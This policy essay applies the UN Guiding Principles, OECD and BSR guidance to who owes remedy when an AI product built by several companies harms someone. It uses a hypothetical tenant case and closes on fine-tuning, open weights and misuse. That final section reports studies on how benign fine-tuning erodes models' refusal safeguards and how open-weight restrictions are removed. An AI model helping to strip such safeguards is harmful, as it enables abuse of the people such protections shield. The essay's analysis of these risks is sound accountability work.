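# Who owes remedy when a general-purpose AI model contributes to harm

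## The duty to remedy and the companies behind an AI product

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set an international standard for how states and companies should deal with the harm that business does to people's rights. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the 31 principles in June 2011. They cover every state and every company, whatever its size, sector or ownership. They predate today's general-purpose AI models, which are trained for no single task so that other companies can build many kinds of products on them. But Principle 22, which is about who should help to remedy a harm, matters a good deal for these models, because several companies have usually worked on an AI product by the time it harms someone, and somebody has to work out which of them, if any, owes that person a remedy.

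### The three pillars and Principle 22

The principles have three pillars. Under one, the state duty to protect, governments must take suitable steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuses by companies on their territory. A government that takes no such steps can breach its own obligations, though it is not responsible for everything a private firm does wrong.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights use "must" for states and "should" for companies. Under the corporate responsibility to respect human rights, companies should avoid infringing people's rights and address any harm they have a part in. This responsibility holds even where the local government fails in its own duty, and it can go further than local law. Doing good elsewhere does not release a company from it.

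Under the remaining pillar, access to remedy, states must make sure that people harmed on their territory can get an effective remedy, and companies should set up or join complaint procedures. This is because, in the words of a later United Nations report, rights "mean little in practice" without effective remedies.

Under Principle 22, companies that find they have caused or contributed to a harm should "provide for or cooperate in" its remedy "through legitimate processes". A company can therefore pay for a remedy itself or take part in someone else's process, and one that contributed to a harm does not necessarily have to pay for the whole remedy. Even a company with good policies can owe remedy, since the commentary recognises that companies may do harm they neither foresaw nor managed to prevent. Under Principle 13, omissions count as well as acts. A company whose product is only linked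 to the harm through a business partner has no duty to provide remedy, though it may choose to help. A lot of money therefore depends on whether a company contributed to a harm or was only linked to it, and there are separate tests for telling the two apart.

The duty starts when the company itself identifies that it caused or contributed to the harm. This is a weakness, because the company that would owe the remedy makes the first judgment. A company that never looks, or looks and decides it played no part, appears to have nothing to remedy. The drafters foresaw disputes and point to courts and complaint bodies to settle them. Companies should also check for harm routinely, which the UN calls human rights due diligence.

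The principles do not bind a company by themselves. The United Nations states that they create no new obligations in international law, and the commentary to Principle 12 distinguishes the responsibility to respect rights from legal liability, which national law defines. Nobody can sue a lab simply for breaching Principle 22. When the principles do work, they work through a company's own promises, its contracts, and laws that borrow from them.

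### Five forms of remedy

Remedy includes more than money. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, groups remedies under five headings in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (February 2026). For these it cites *Access to remedy and the technology sector* (2021), a paper from B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies.

| Form | What it means | An AI example |
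|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Putting the person back where they would have been without the harm | A welfare agency restores a benefit that its AI tool wrongly stopped |
| Compensation | Money for losses that someone can put a figure on, such as lost earnings or medical costs | A company pays writers whose copyright it infringed |
| Rehabilitation | Medical or psychological care, or legal and social services | A company provides free healthcare to people whose health its product damaged |
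| Satisfaction | Acknowledging the facts, apologising, or punishing those responsible | A lab publishes a post that admits the error |
| Guarantee of non-repetition | Steps against a recurrence, such as changing a policy or shutting the system down | A lab trains its model further so that the same harm does not happen again |

The welfare example is hypothetical. The others follow suggestions in *Practitioner Guidance for Human Rights-Based AI Governance* (2025) by BSR, a non-profit consultancy that advises companies on human rights. "Satisfaction" is a term from international law and is closer in meaning to acknowledgement than to customer satisfaction.

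One form of remedy is often not enough. A lab that retrains its model protects other people from the same harm but does nothing for the person already harmed, and paying that person does not prevent the harm from happening again. OHCHR B-Tech holds that the people harmed are the best judges of whether a remedy works, which makes it harder for a company to treat a software update as sufficient. According to Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the UN Guiding Principles, the forms of remedy they list, apart from criminal sanctions, can also be provided outside the courts.

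### Where a harmed person can complain

A complaint channel, which the UN texts call a "grievance mechanism", is any regular procedure through which people can raise a harm and seek remedy. A complaint can be based on a statute, a contract, a promise or a general notion of fairness. What a person can get from it depends a lot on who runs the channel.

Courts can order a company to pay, and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights treat them as central to access to remedy. But courts may be hard to use for someone with a modest loss. The commentary to Principle 26 mentions high costs, difficulty finding a lawyer, and the gap between the two sides in money, information and expertise. A report to the UN Human Rights Council describes remedies under domestic law as "patchy, unpredictable, often ineffective and fragile".

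Some state bodies other than courts take complaints, including ombudspersons, inspectorates, national human rights institutions and National Contact Points. Governments set up National Contact Points to promote the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and to handle complaints that a company has not followed them. A National Contact Point can mediate and publish its conclusions, but it cannot force a company to pay.

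Companies can also run their own complaint channels, alone or with others. Under Principle 29, these should be open to anyone the company's activities may harm. People need not try elsewhere first or show that the harm amounts to a human rights abuse. The channels' advantages are speed and low cost, but a company may end up hearing a complaint against itself. To address this, the UN sets out eight criteria for judging such channels in Principle 31 and says companies should not use the channels to keep people out of court.

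The OECD lists two further routes to remedy. The company may act without any dispute procedure, or an independent panel may audit the algorithm. The audit seems an odd fit, since it repairs nothing until somebody acts on its findings.

### Developer, fine-tuner, deployer, user

To complain to the right company, people need some idea of which companies are involved. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) traces a product from its data to its users. Suppliers collect, label and sell data. The developer, or lab, trains the general-purpose model on that data, tests it and sets the terms on which others may use it. A fine-tuner, which BSR calls a downstream developer, trains the model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset or builds an app around it. A deployer offers the product to users or has its own staff use it. The user writes prompts and acts on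 the output.

BSR lists different risks at each stage, including weak safeguards and too little openness by the developer, bad choices in further training by the fine-tuner, and ineffective human oversight by the deployer. Users may also rely too heavily on the output.

Remedy is hard because knowledge of a harm and the power to fix it are split between different companies in this chain. The lab can change the model, but it is several layers away from the user and may not know what people use the model for. The deployer can see the people whom the product affects, but often lacks the technical skill to spot a fault or the money to fix one. BSR points out that once a lab has sold access to its model, it has no commercial need to deal with the companies that build on it, so a report of a recurring error can reach the lab and go no further.

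BSR concludes that full protection at the level of the model may be neither possible nor appropriate, because the lab cannot know all the uses in advance. This conclusion suits the labs, and BSR's members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The argument is sound for risks that depend on a use the lab could not foresee, but much weaker for faults that people have already reported to the lab.

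These roles describe activities, and one company can take on several, as OpenAI does in BSR's example of ChatGPT. OpenAI supplies part of the training data, including data from consenting users and synthetic data from its models. It trains the underlying model (GPT-4o when BSR was writing), tunes it for conversation, designs the app and offers it directly to the public. This makes OpenAI supplier, developer, fine-tuner and deployer at once, and a person harmed by ChatGPT has few other companies to seek remedy from. If a software firm pays for access to the same model and builds its own product, OpenAI is the developer and other companies may fill the later roles. Working out who did what therefore has to start with the particular product, because a company's roles can differ between products.

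The person harmed may never have used the product. In BSR's example, a paralegal uses an AI tool to prepare documents for a court case, and the client bears the consequences. Patients are in the same position when clinicians use such tools, and so are welfare applicants when agency staff use them. A complaint button inside the app does not help these people. They often have not agreed to any terms of service and have no copy of the conversation, and some will not know that AI was involved.

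### The OECD's guidance for AI companies

The Guiding Principles give no instructions for a chain like this one. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* is an attempt to supply some. It is voluntary and builds on two older OECD standards, the AI Principles and the guidelines for multinational companies for which National Contact Points exist. Companies should, under the guidance:

1. write responsible conduct into their policies and management systems;
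2. identify and assess actual and possible harms;
3. stop, prevent or reduce those harms;
4. track whether their measures work;
5. communicate what they have done;
6. provide remedy, or cooperate in it, when appropriate.

The steps overlap and repeat. Step six restates Principle 22. A company that caused or contributed to a harm should try to restore the person, as far as possible, to the situation they would be in without it, and in proportion to the scale of the harm. Under the commentary to Principle 22, a company that is only linked to the harm "may take a role" in remedy. The OECD goes a little further and expects such a company to use its leverage, meaning its power to change another company's conduct, to get its business partner to provide a remedy or join in one. This expectation would apply to an AI lab that was linked to a harm but contributed nothing to it.

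The OECD sorts companies into three groups. The first supplies data, code, computing power or capital for AI. The second designs, builds, deploys and operates AI systems, and includes both labs and firms that modify an existing model for a particular use. The third uses AI in its own operations, products or services, and can include banks and manufacturers. The OECD calls companies in this third group "users", whereas BSR uses the word for individual people. The groups are not rigid, and a company can belong to more than one. They also include small firms, although the OECD wants these firms' efforts to be in proportion to their size and asks larger companies to support them.

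According to the OECD, other AI frameworks deal with remedy less fully, and the cross-references in its guidance support this. On tracking and communication, the guidance cites provisions of the EU's AI Act and of the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute. On remedy it cites neither, though it does cite Article 12 of the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, a law about companies in general.

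Yet the OECD devotes only two pages to remedy, compared with about a dozen to preventing harm, and gives no worked example of several companies sharing one remedy. In *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, a civil-society assessment, OECD Watch praises the emphasis on consulting affected people but finds too few worked examples of the harms AI can cause. It also complains that the OECD only hints at the gaps that other AI standards and laws leave on remedy, instead of spelling them out.

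The guidance is voluntary, but it may matter more in practice than that suggests. The OECD offers it to National Contact Points to help them decide complaints, and notes that legislators are increasingly writing this kind of due diligence into law. But the OECD also warns companies not to treat the guidance as a blueprint for complying with those laws.

### The tenant case

In a hypothetical case, a lab trains a general-purpose model. A software firm fine-tunes the model and sells it as a housing-advice assistant, and a housing charity gives the assistant to its caseworkers. A tenant with a court case asks the charity for help. The caseworker asks the assistant for the court deadline and passes on the answer, which is wrong. The tenant misses the real deadline and loses $12,000.

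All three organisations had made mistakes beforehand. The lab had received reports that its model misstated legal deadlines but had given no warning. The software firm had trained the assistant on outdated rules. The charity had stopped having a lawyer check the advice.

The Guiding Principles probably cover such a case, even though losing $12,000 is not in itself a human rights abuse. BSR's list of internationally recognised rights includes due process and fair trial, as well as adequate living standards, and a missed deadline in a housing case can affect both. One could argue that an honest mistake about a date is too small to infringe anybody's rights. Even then, the tenant could use a company-run complaint channel, because Principle 29 does not require a complaint to amount to an abuse.

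Both standards seem to cover the charity, although it is hardly a business in the ordinary sense. The United Nations addresses enterprises "regardless of their size, sector, location, ownership and structure", and OECD Watch counts hospitals and universities, which also provide services to the public, among the AI users that the OECD guidance covers. The charity's size affects how elaborate its procedures need to be, but not whether it is responsible. Neither standard covers the caseworker as an individual, so the caseworker's part in the mistake is best treated as the charity's own.

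The lab, the software firm and the charity may therefore all have contributed to the harm. The lab's silence and the charity's missing check are omissions, which Principle 13 treats the same way as acts. Each party can blame the other two with some justification. The tenant has dealt only with the charity, has no contract with the lab or the software firm, and cannot know about the reports the lab received.

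## Deciding whether a company caused, contributed to or is only linked to a harm

The duty to remedy covers companies that caused or contributed to a harm, but not those only linked to it. The Guiding Principles give little help in telling these three categories apart. Most of the detail comes from later guidance by the OECD, BSR and OHCHR, the UN human rights office. OHCHR set out its reasoning in 2017, when BankTrack, a non-governmental organisation, asked how the principles apply to banks.

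### The test as a sequence of questions

OHCHR considers a complete checklist impossible. Still, the criteria in the three sets of guidance fit fairly well into a series of questions:

1. Was the company's conduct enough to produce the harm by itself? If so, the company caused it.
2. If not, did the company produce the harm together with others, or make it possible or more likely for someone else to do it? If it did neither, it is at most linked to the harm.
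3. Was its part substantial? A trivial part does not count as a contribution.
4. Did the company know of the risk, or should it have known?
5. Did it take reasonable steps against that risk? If it did, it is probably only linked to the harm. If it did not, it contributed.

Few companies in an AI chain cause a harm in this strict sense. OHCHR's example is a bank that discriminates against women when it hires, and BSR's is a company that designs a biased recruiting tool and then uses it on applicants. In both cases, the harm can occur without anyone else's mistake. Harm from a chatbot's wrong answer, however, usually depends on the model, any further training and somebody relying on the answer.

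Most cases therefore turn on whether the company facilitated or incentivised the harm. A company facilitates a harm when it adds to the conditions that allow someone else to do it. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), which draws on work by B-Tech, gives as examples customising a product in a way that makes misuse easier and supplying a component that becomes critical to a harmful use. A company incentivises a harm when it makes someone else more likely to do it. OHCHR describes a bank that advises a client to cut costs on an infrastructure project, even though the cuts make it much more likely that people nearby will lose their livelihoods. Incentivising requires a particular act or decision, so a business relationship alone is not enough.

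The standards differ slightly over how large a contribution must be. The OECD requires it to be substantial, which excludes minor or trivial contributions. OHCHR notes that the Guiding Principles contain no such threshold, but it reaches much the same result, because an act with only a trivial effect on someone's decisions does not make the harm more likely. A company that played a small but real part in a harm probably has a better case under the OECD's wording for denying that it contributed.

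Foreseeability covers what a company should have known as well as what it did know. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by not looking for risks. In another of OHCHR's examples, a bank finances an infrastructure project that clearly risks forcing people from their homes. The bank may have contributed to the displacement if it knew or should have known of the risk and took no steps to get its client to reduce it. BSR reasons in the same way about a firm that builds an image-generation app and does nothing to stop users from making nude pictures of real people. The firm may be contributing to the harm, since it could reasonably have foreseen that use.

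OHCHR assesses a company's safeguards by the quality of its human rights due diligence, and a good policy that staff ignore does not help. How much a company should do depends on its size, the complexity of its business and, above all, how severe the possible harm is, which leaves a lot of room for argument.

### The OECD's scenarios

The OECD illustrates the three degrees of involvement with invented companies. Company V develops a generative model and offers it to the public itself. It trains the model on scraped public data and on private data it collects when people subscribe and type prompts. It does not properly inform users about this, and the model leaks private data in its outputs. According to the OECD, Company V causes the privacy harm.

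This case is easy because Company V both developed and deployed the model. But Company V would arguably still cause the harm if another firm deployed the model, since the leaked data would still come from Company V's own collection and training. Leaks of training data may be one of the few harms that a lab can cause even when several other companies stand between it and the person harmed.

Company X sells software that monitors workers through cameras, emails and internal messages. The software can flag fatigue, aggression towards colleagues or frequent criticism of the employer. One buyer, Company A, has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. Company A uses the software in a warehouse, and the results help it decide to dismiss employees it believes are organising a union. The OECD finds that Company X contributed to this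 harm because it designed a product whose intended use was likely to cause harm, gave it too few safeguards, and sold it to a customer whose record made harm more likely.

In the OECD's next version of the example, an academic institution gets access to the same software to study worker productivity, but also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. This time Company X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the use the institution reported was unlikely to cause harm and nothing suggested the institution was a risky customer. The OECD does not say which category Company X falls into, but it is presumably linked to the harm, since the institution used its product.

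The comparison is useful but not entirely convincing. The software is the same in both versions and lacks the same safeguards, so it is hard to see why the institution's employees should have a weaker claim on Company X than the warehouse workers. The best answer is that Company X could have predicted only one of the two misuses. The result then depends heavily on what a seller knows about each buyer, which is a problem for general-purpose models because a lab may sell access to a very large number of customers and know little about most of them. The OECD suggests that AI companies consider collecting information about their customers and restricting access where the risk is high. A lab that collects nothing would find it harder to claim that it was surprised by a customer's misuse.

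In the remaining scenario, the harm happens further up the supply chain. Company Y is developing an AI system to detect a form of skin cancer and buys a set of labelled images from Company B. Company B's workers look through thousands of images, some graphic, and many report that the work has damaged their mental health. Company B offers them no mental health support and has no system for engaging with them. Company Y is directly linked to this harm through its purchase, but it neither causes nor contributes to the harm.

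### When a company knows and does nothing

The OECD describes a company's involvement in a harm as "not static" and warns that Company Y's link to the harm may become a contribution over time if it keeps buying from Company B and takes no steps to reduce the risk.

OHCHR explains how a company that is only linked to a harm could come to contribute to it by failing to act. Suppose a bank learns that a client is doing harm with the bank's money. At that point the bank may only be linked to the harm. But it can raise the problem with the client's board, persuade other banks to join in, or make further finance conditional on a solution. If it fails over time to take reasonable steps like these, its inaction helps the harm continue, and the bank could eventually count as facilitating it, even if the client's conduct hasn't changed.

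A lab that learns of a recurring fault can correct the model or warn the companies that build on it. If the problem lies with a customer, the OECD suggests that a seller can withhold services the AI system needs, such as updates or customer support.

Neither the OECD nor OHCHR says how long a company can stay silent about a harm before it counts as contributing to it. OHCHR says only "eventually", which is too vague to be much help to someone with a complaint. It seems reasonable to expect faster action where the harm is severe and the remedy is cheap. A warning to customers costs a lab very little, so a lab would struggle to justify delaying one for many months.

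According to OHCHR, if an outsider finds a problem first, this does not prove that the company fell short, provided that it had taken reasonable steps to find and prevent such harm. The company must then look into the problem and decide what to do. A company involved in a harm remains involved even if it lacks leverage, though it can do less about the harm.

### BSR's analysis of the AI chain

BSR applied the test to generative AI in its 2025 assessment of the value chain. It expects deployers or users to be the most likely cause of harm from the technology's use. Data suppliers and labs are less likely to cause harm by themselves. If an AI tool repeats racial stereotypes, for instance, the data supplier, the lab and the fine-tuner may all have done or failed to do something that mattered, and it may be impossible to find a single cause.

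In most cases, the dispute will be about whether a company contributed to a harm or is only linked to it. BSR expects that companies in the chain will usually be at least linked to the harm, because the final product needs the work of each of them. It allows for exceptions in which a company causes the harm itself. A supplier that puts protected works into a dataset causes harm to property rights. A developer can cause harm with a tool that violates rights even when people use it as intended, such as an app that "undresses" people in photographs.

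The claim about deployers seems inconsistent with BSR's definition, under which a company causes a harm only if its actions alone are enough to produce it. An employer that deliberately screens job applicants by race could meet that definition. A deployer that passes on a model's false answer probably does not, because it needed the model to produce the answer.

Another difficulty is that the Guiding Principles do not cover individual users. If a user causes the harm and every company behind the tool is only linked to it, nobody in the chain owes the harmed person a remedy under the Principles.

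### The banks' dispute of 2017

A lab might go further than BSR and argue that a company selling a general-purpose product can only ever be linked to what its customers do with it. The Thun Group of Banks, then eleven banks including Barclays, Deutsche Bank and J.P. Morgan, made a very similar argument in a January 2017 discussion paper on the Guiding Principles in corporate and investment banking. The group held that banks would generally cause or contribute to harm only through their own activities, such as their employment practices. Banks would then only be linked to harm that clients did with the banks' money, and would owe no remedy for it.

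John Ruggie, who had produced the Guiding Principles as a UN special representative, replied within weeks. In *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, Ruggie (2017) called the banks' reading "arbitrary and inconsistent" with the principles. He argued that contribution and linkage lie on a continuum, and that where a case falls depends on factors such as how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it could or should have known about the harm, and how good its efforts to prevent it were. The banks' definition left out all of these factors. Because the definition ruled out banks contributing to a client's harm, their paper did not discuss remedy.

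The banks had also argued that they were further removed from harm when they made general corporate loans than when they lent for a particular project. This part of the dispute is the closest to general-purpose AI, because a general loan, like a general-purpose model, has no fixed use when the customer gets it. Ruggie countered with the example of a general loan to a private prison company facing allegations of severe abuse. He argued that the bank should investigate very thoroughly and attach strict conditions. If it does neither and lends anyway, it contributes to any resulting harm, even though the loan was not for a specific project.

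OHCHR agreed with Ruggie that banks can contribute to harm through their clients, but it does not treat a loan as facilitating harm merely because the borrower later causes some. A bank contributes when it fails to act on a risk that it knew or should have known about. In OHCHR's example, a bank is one of several lenders to a project, and the client breaks agreed standards and its own policies, putting workers' health at risk. The bank has not contributed to this, but it should use whatever leverage it has once it finds out.

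At their annual meeting in June 2017, the banks agreed to clarify the paper, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Thun Group of Banks releases new Paper*. BankTrack's *How banks contribute to human rights abuses* describes the change in their position as slight. The Thun Group of Banks (2017) focused its December revision on direct linkage, so the paper still said little about what a bank should do after contributing to a harm. *Steps forward and steps back on the road to access to remedy* argues that the dispute shifted attention back to whether banks can contribute to abuses through their finance and away from how they might remedy them.

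A lab shapes how its model behaves, and a model error can itself be the source of the harm, whereas the money a bank lends has no behaviour of its own. This should make it easier to show that a lab contributed to a harm than that a bank did. But a bank normally examines a corporate client before lending, while a lab may know almost nothing about a customer that signs up online, so many particular uses will be harder for it to foresee. Although OHCHR's advice was about corporate and investment banks and is not binding, its reasoning did not depend on anything peculiar to money. A lab that claimed to be only ever linked to harm would need to answer that reasoning.

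### Whether safeguards end the duty to remedy

According to OHCHR's advice to the banks, a bank that knows of a risk and takes reasonable steps to prevent harm is in principle only linked to any harm that still occurs. BSR later applied this rule to AI, holding that adequate safeguards can move an AI company from contributing to a harm to being linked to it, which ends its duty to provide or cooperate in remedy. In one of BSR's examples, bad actors get around a chatbot's strong protections to spread disinformation, and the developer is only linked to the result.

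OHCHR has good reason to judge contribution by what a company did or failed to do. If harm alone were enough, a company would have contributed to every harm associated with its products, however hard it had tried to prevent them, and OHCHR considers that unreasonable. The rule also gives companies a reason to take precautions.

A lab can test its model thoroughly, publish the weaknesses it finds and respond quickly to reports, and somebody may still lose their home because of a wrong answer. If BSR is right, the lab owes that person nothing, even though their loss is no smaller because the lab was careful. This conclusion also fits poorly with the commentary to Principle 22, under which even a company with good policies can owe remedy.

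However, the defence is narrower than BSR's summary suggests. It concerns whether a company contributed to a harm or is only linked to it, so it does not help a company that caused the harm by itself. A lab that deploys its own model may therefore be unable to use a defence that would be available if it sold the same model through other firms.

BSR's own flowchart is also fairly strict. A company that did not cause the harm counts as merely linked only if its due diligence was good enough and it did not facilitate or incentivise the harm; both conditions must be met. The safeguards also have to address the risk in question, so a good filter for hate speech is no defence to a complaint about wrong court deadlines.

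Another problem is that the company is the first to judge whether its own safeguards were adequate. Under OHCHR's advice, a company that disputes its part in a harm need not provide remedy until a court or another binding process requires it to. Until then, it should cooperate in good faith with legitimate processes, and this might include explaining what its safeguards were.

Defenders of the rule can reply that a linked company should still use its leverage to get others to provide remedy. Labs may have quite a lot of it. The OECD mentions foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, as possible "control points", where a few companies have business relationships with many others. A fine-tuner might ignore a single harmed person but would find it harder to ignore the lab whose model it needs. Customers have less leverage over labs because, as the OECD accepts, they may find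 it difficult or impossible to leave the few developers of general-purpose AI.

This reply works only if another company owes the remedy and can afford it. If the fine-tuner has gone bankrupt or had adequate safeguards, the lab has nobody to pressure.

BSR also describes a "remedy ecosystem", in which courts, public bodies and non-profit organisations provide remedy alongside companies. This makes most sense for harms that build up across society, such as disinformation or job losses, which no single company could put right. Where several companies need to act together to help a harmed person, BSR wants a single point of contact to coordinate them and prevent "finger-pointing". This would spare people from chasing each company in turn. But if every company is only linked to the harm, the contact would have no one to collect from, and the money would have to come from an outside source, such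 as insurance or a fund.

The rule about safeguards seems fair to companies but incomplete as a system of remedy, because neither reply guarantees a remedy to a person whom several careful companies have together harmed.

### Classifying the companies in the tenant case

In the tenant case, none of the three organisations caused the invented $12,000 loss by itself.

The charity comes closest to having caused the harm. It gave the tenant the wrong date, and it had stopped having a lawyer check the advice. But its conduct was harmful only because the assistant's answer was wrong, so contribution fits better, although BSR's generalisation about deployers would make the charity the likely cause. On either view, it should help with remedy. As a contributor, the charity could argue that it had adequate safeguards, but that argument is weak because it had dropped the main one, the lawyer's check.

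The software firm contributed too. Training the assistant on outdated rules made a wrong deadline more likely, and a firm that sells housing advice should know that court rules change. Nothing in the facts suggests that the firm had a safeguard against this.

The lab is the hardest to classify. If it had passed on the reports of wrong deadlines, the software firm might have tested the assistant's answers, or the charity might have kept its lawyer. The lab probably contributed to the loss, because it knew of the risk and took no reasonable step against it, much like the bank in OHCHR's displacement example. Its best defence is that its part was trivial, because the software firm's outdated rules were enough to explain the wrong date. If the evidence supported that, the lab would only be linked to the loss.

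Now suppose that nobody had reported the fault to the lab and everything else is the same. The answer then depends on whether the lab should have known. If it had tested the model on legal questions, told its customers about the weaknesses it found and given people a working way to report errors, it is probably only linked to the harm. If it had done none of this, the lack of reports would do little to excuse it.

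| Company | Conduct before the loss | If the lab had received reports | If the lab had received none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Gave no warning about wrong legal deadlines | Probably contributed | Probably only linked, if it had taken reasonable steps to find such faults |
| Software firm | Trained the assistant on outdated rules | Contributed | Contributed |
| Charity | Stopped having a lawyer check the advice | Contributed | Contributed |

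The tenant loses $12,000 in both versions. But in the version without reports, a careful lab has no duty to provide remedy, so the tenant depends on a software firm and a charity that may have much less money than the lab. The lab should still press the software firm to provide its share of the remedy.

Once the tenant's complaint reaches the lab, the lab knows about the fault. If it then leaves the model unchanged and warns nobody, it will probably have contributed to any harm the same fault later causes to someone else. Learning of the fault does not make the lab a contributor to the tenant's loss, which had already happened.

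## How fine-tuning, open weights and user misuse change the answer

In the tenant case, the lab sells access to a model it still controls, and nobody means any harm. Many real cases are different. Someone else's fine-tuning may have damaged the lab's safeguards, the lab may have let anyone download the model, or the user may have set out to hurt somebody. In each situation the lab can argue, sometimes with good reason, that the harm was someone else's doing.

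### Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards

Labs usually train their models to refuse dangerous or abusive requests. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and can undo some of that training even when the new data is harmless. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested three freely downloadable models after fine-tuning them on Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Their responses to harmful requests were scored from 0 (no help) to 1 (full help). The average was 0.30 for a Llama model and 0.20 and 0.22 for two Qwen models, all substantially higher than before fine-tuning.

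*DataShield* (2026) examined what changes inside a model during this kind of training. Harmful and harmless requests still produced clearly different internal activity afterwards, but the model complied with the harmful ones more often. A fine-tuner therefore cannot assume that a model that correctly labels a request as harmful will refuse it.

Screening the fine-tuning data doesn't fully protect a model's safeguards either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o checks customers' data for explicitly harmful examples, but that ordinary data can also weaken the safeguards.

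A lab whose customer damages the model's safeguards in this way can fairly point out that the original model would have refused. But researchers had published work on the problem by 2024, so a lab that lets customers fine-tune its models should foresee it. The lab can tell customers to test the model again after training, and can do some of that testing itself if the training runs on its own servers. A fine-tuner that ignored a clear warning bears the most responsibility. If the lab gave no warning and the fine-tuner ran no tests, both probably contributed to the harm.

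Labs may also be able to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning better. The Dolly study repeated its experiment on pruned models, which had some of their weights removed before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the pruned Llama model scored 88% lower than the ordinary one, but the larger of the two Qwen models scored only 32% lower. If such methods become reliable, a lab that does not use them will find it harder to blame the fine-tuner.

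These experiments tested whether fairly small models from 2024 refuse harmful requests, so they do not show that fine-tuning makes a model worse at getting court deadlines right. In the tenant case, the software firm's outdated rules matter much more than any loss of safeguards.

### When EU law treats the modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act places many of its duties on the "provider", roughly the company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that modifies someone else's system or model can also become a provider, though the rules differ for systems and general-purpose models.

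Article 25 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. A company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider must then hand over information and cooperate, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

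These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed this part of the Act until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The housing-advice assistant would probably fall outside Article 25 anyway, because it informs caseworkers and does not decide who gets housing or benefits.

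Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a company or person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if their training uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as happening only in exceptional circumstances. Cuatrecasas lists no change to this criterion among the 2026 amendments, though the criterion comes from the guidelines and not from the Act.

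A firm that fine-tunes a large model for housing advice would fall far short of the one-third threshold. So would the researchers who trained their models on Dolly, even though their training was enough to weaken the safeguards. The criterion measures the amount of training, which is a poor guide to the damage it caused. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the figure is only indicative and that the underlying test is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One could argue that a small modification that removes the safeguards passes that test, but the Commission's emphasis on exceptional cases makes this uncertain.

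A modifier that becomes a provider takes on duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The lab remains responsible for the original model. If the lab fine-tunes the model itself, the law treats the result as the same model, however much computing power the lab used.

Provider status determines who must follow the Act's rules, not who owes remedy under the Guiding Principles. A fine-tuner far below the threshold can still have contributed to a harm, and so can the lab, regardless of who must reimburse whom under their contract.

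### Open weights and the loss of control

A lab that sells access to a model usually keeps the weights on servers it controls, so it can look for misuse, correct the model and cut customers off. Some labs instead publish the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. An open-weight lab generally cannot see what people ask the model. It also cannot patch or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so these stay in circulation even if it releases a safer version. Users can also remove restrictions from such models much more easily, as Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) notes.

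An American lawsuit raises the question of whether this makes a developer more or less responsible. Three Tennessee teenagers had sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexual abuse images that a perpetrator had made from their photographs. In July 2026 they added Stability AI, which makes the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. They allege that an app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability AI's models.

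According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the plaintiffs accuse Stability AI of releasing the first version of Stable Diffusion knowing that its training data included child sexual abuse material. They also claim that the company strengthened the safeguards in version 2 and weakened them again after users complained. The allegations are unproven, and the company rejects any suggestion that safety is not a top priority and says it has "implemented robust safeguards". Michigan Public mentions a research paper which found that a more recent version produced a higher proportion of sexual content than version 2, which had been much less popular. This finding fits the plaintiffs' account of what changed but does not establish why it changed.

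One argument for holding open-weight labs less responsible is that they have little control over a model after release. OHCHR asks whether a company took reasonable steps, and few are available once the weights are public. The lab may never have heard of the firm that built the harmful app, let alone agreed to supply it, and that firm may have deliberately removed the lab's protections. Somebody will probably misuse any popular model, so if foreseeable misuse were enough to make a lab a contributor, every open-weight lab would be contributing to countless harms. Labs might then stop publishing weights, which would hurt the researchers and small organisations that use them for good purposes.

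The argument for more responsibility is that the lab chose to give up control knowing it could not get it back. A lab that sells access can correct some of its mistakes later, but an open-weight lab has to take most of its precautions before release, so it should test more thoroughly and withhold the weights if a serious risk remains. The plaintiffs make a similar argument when they say Stability AI knew people would "foreseeably" use a model capable of sexual images to make such images of children.

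Lack of control is a good excuse for not repairing a fault discovered after release, but a poor one for a risk the lab could have foreseen. Under OHCHR's reasoning, the important questions would be what the lab knew when it published the weights and which precautions were available. If the claims about version 2 are true, Stability AI is in a difficult position, because it had already shown that it could filter its training data. Its best answer might be that the filter also spoiled the model for legitimate uses.

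Free and open-source models can be exempt from some provider duties under the EU's AI Act, but not if they pose systemic risk or the developer makes money from them, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. This exemption concerns compliance with the Act and has little bearing on remedy.

### Misuse and the Grok images

The Guiding Principles do not cover individual users, so even when a user commits a crime, determining what the companies behind the tool owe still requires assessing each company's own conduct.

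Around January 2026, for example, people used Grok to make sexualised images. xAI developed Grok and the social network X deployed it, but both belonged to Musk's group of companies, so they could blame only the users for the harm, not a separate business.

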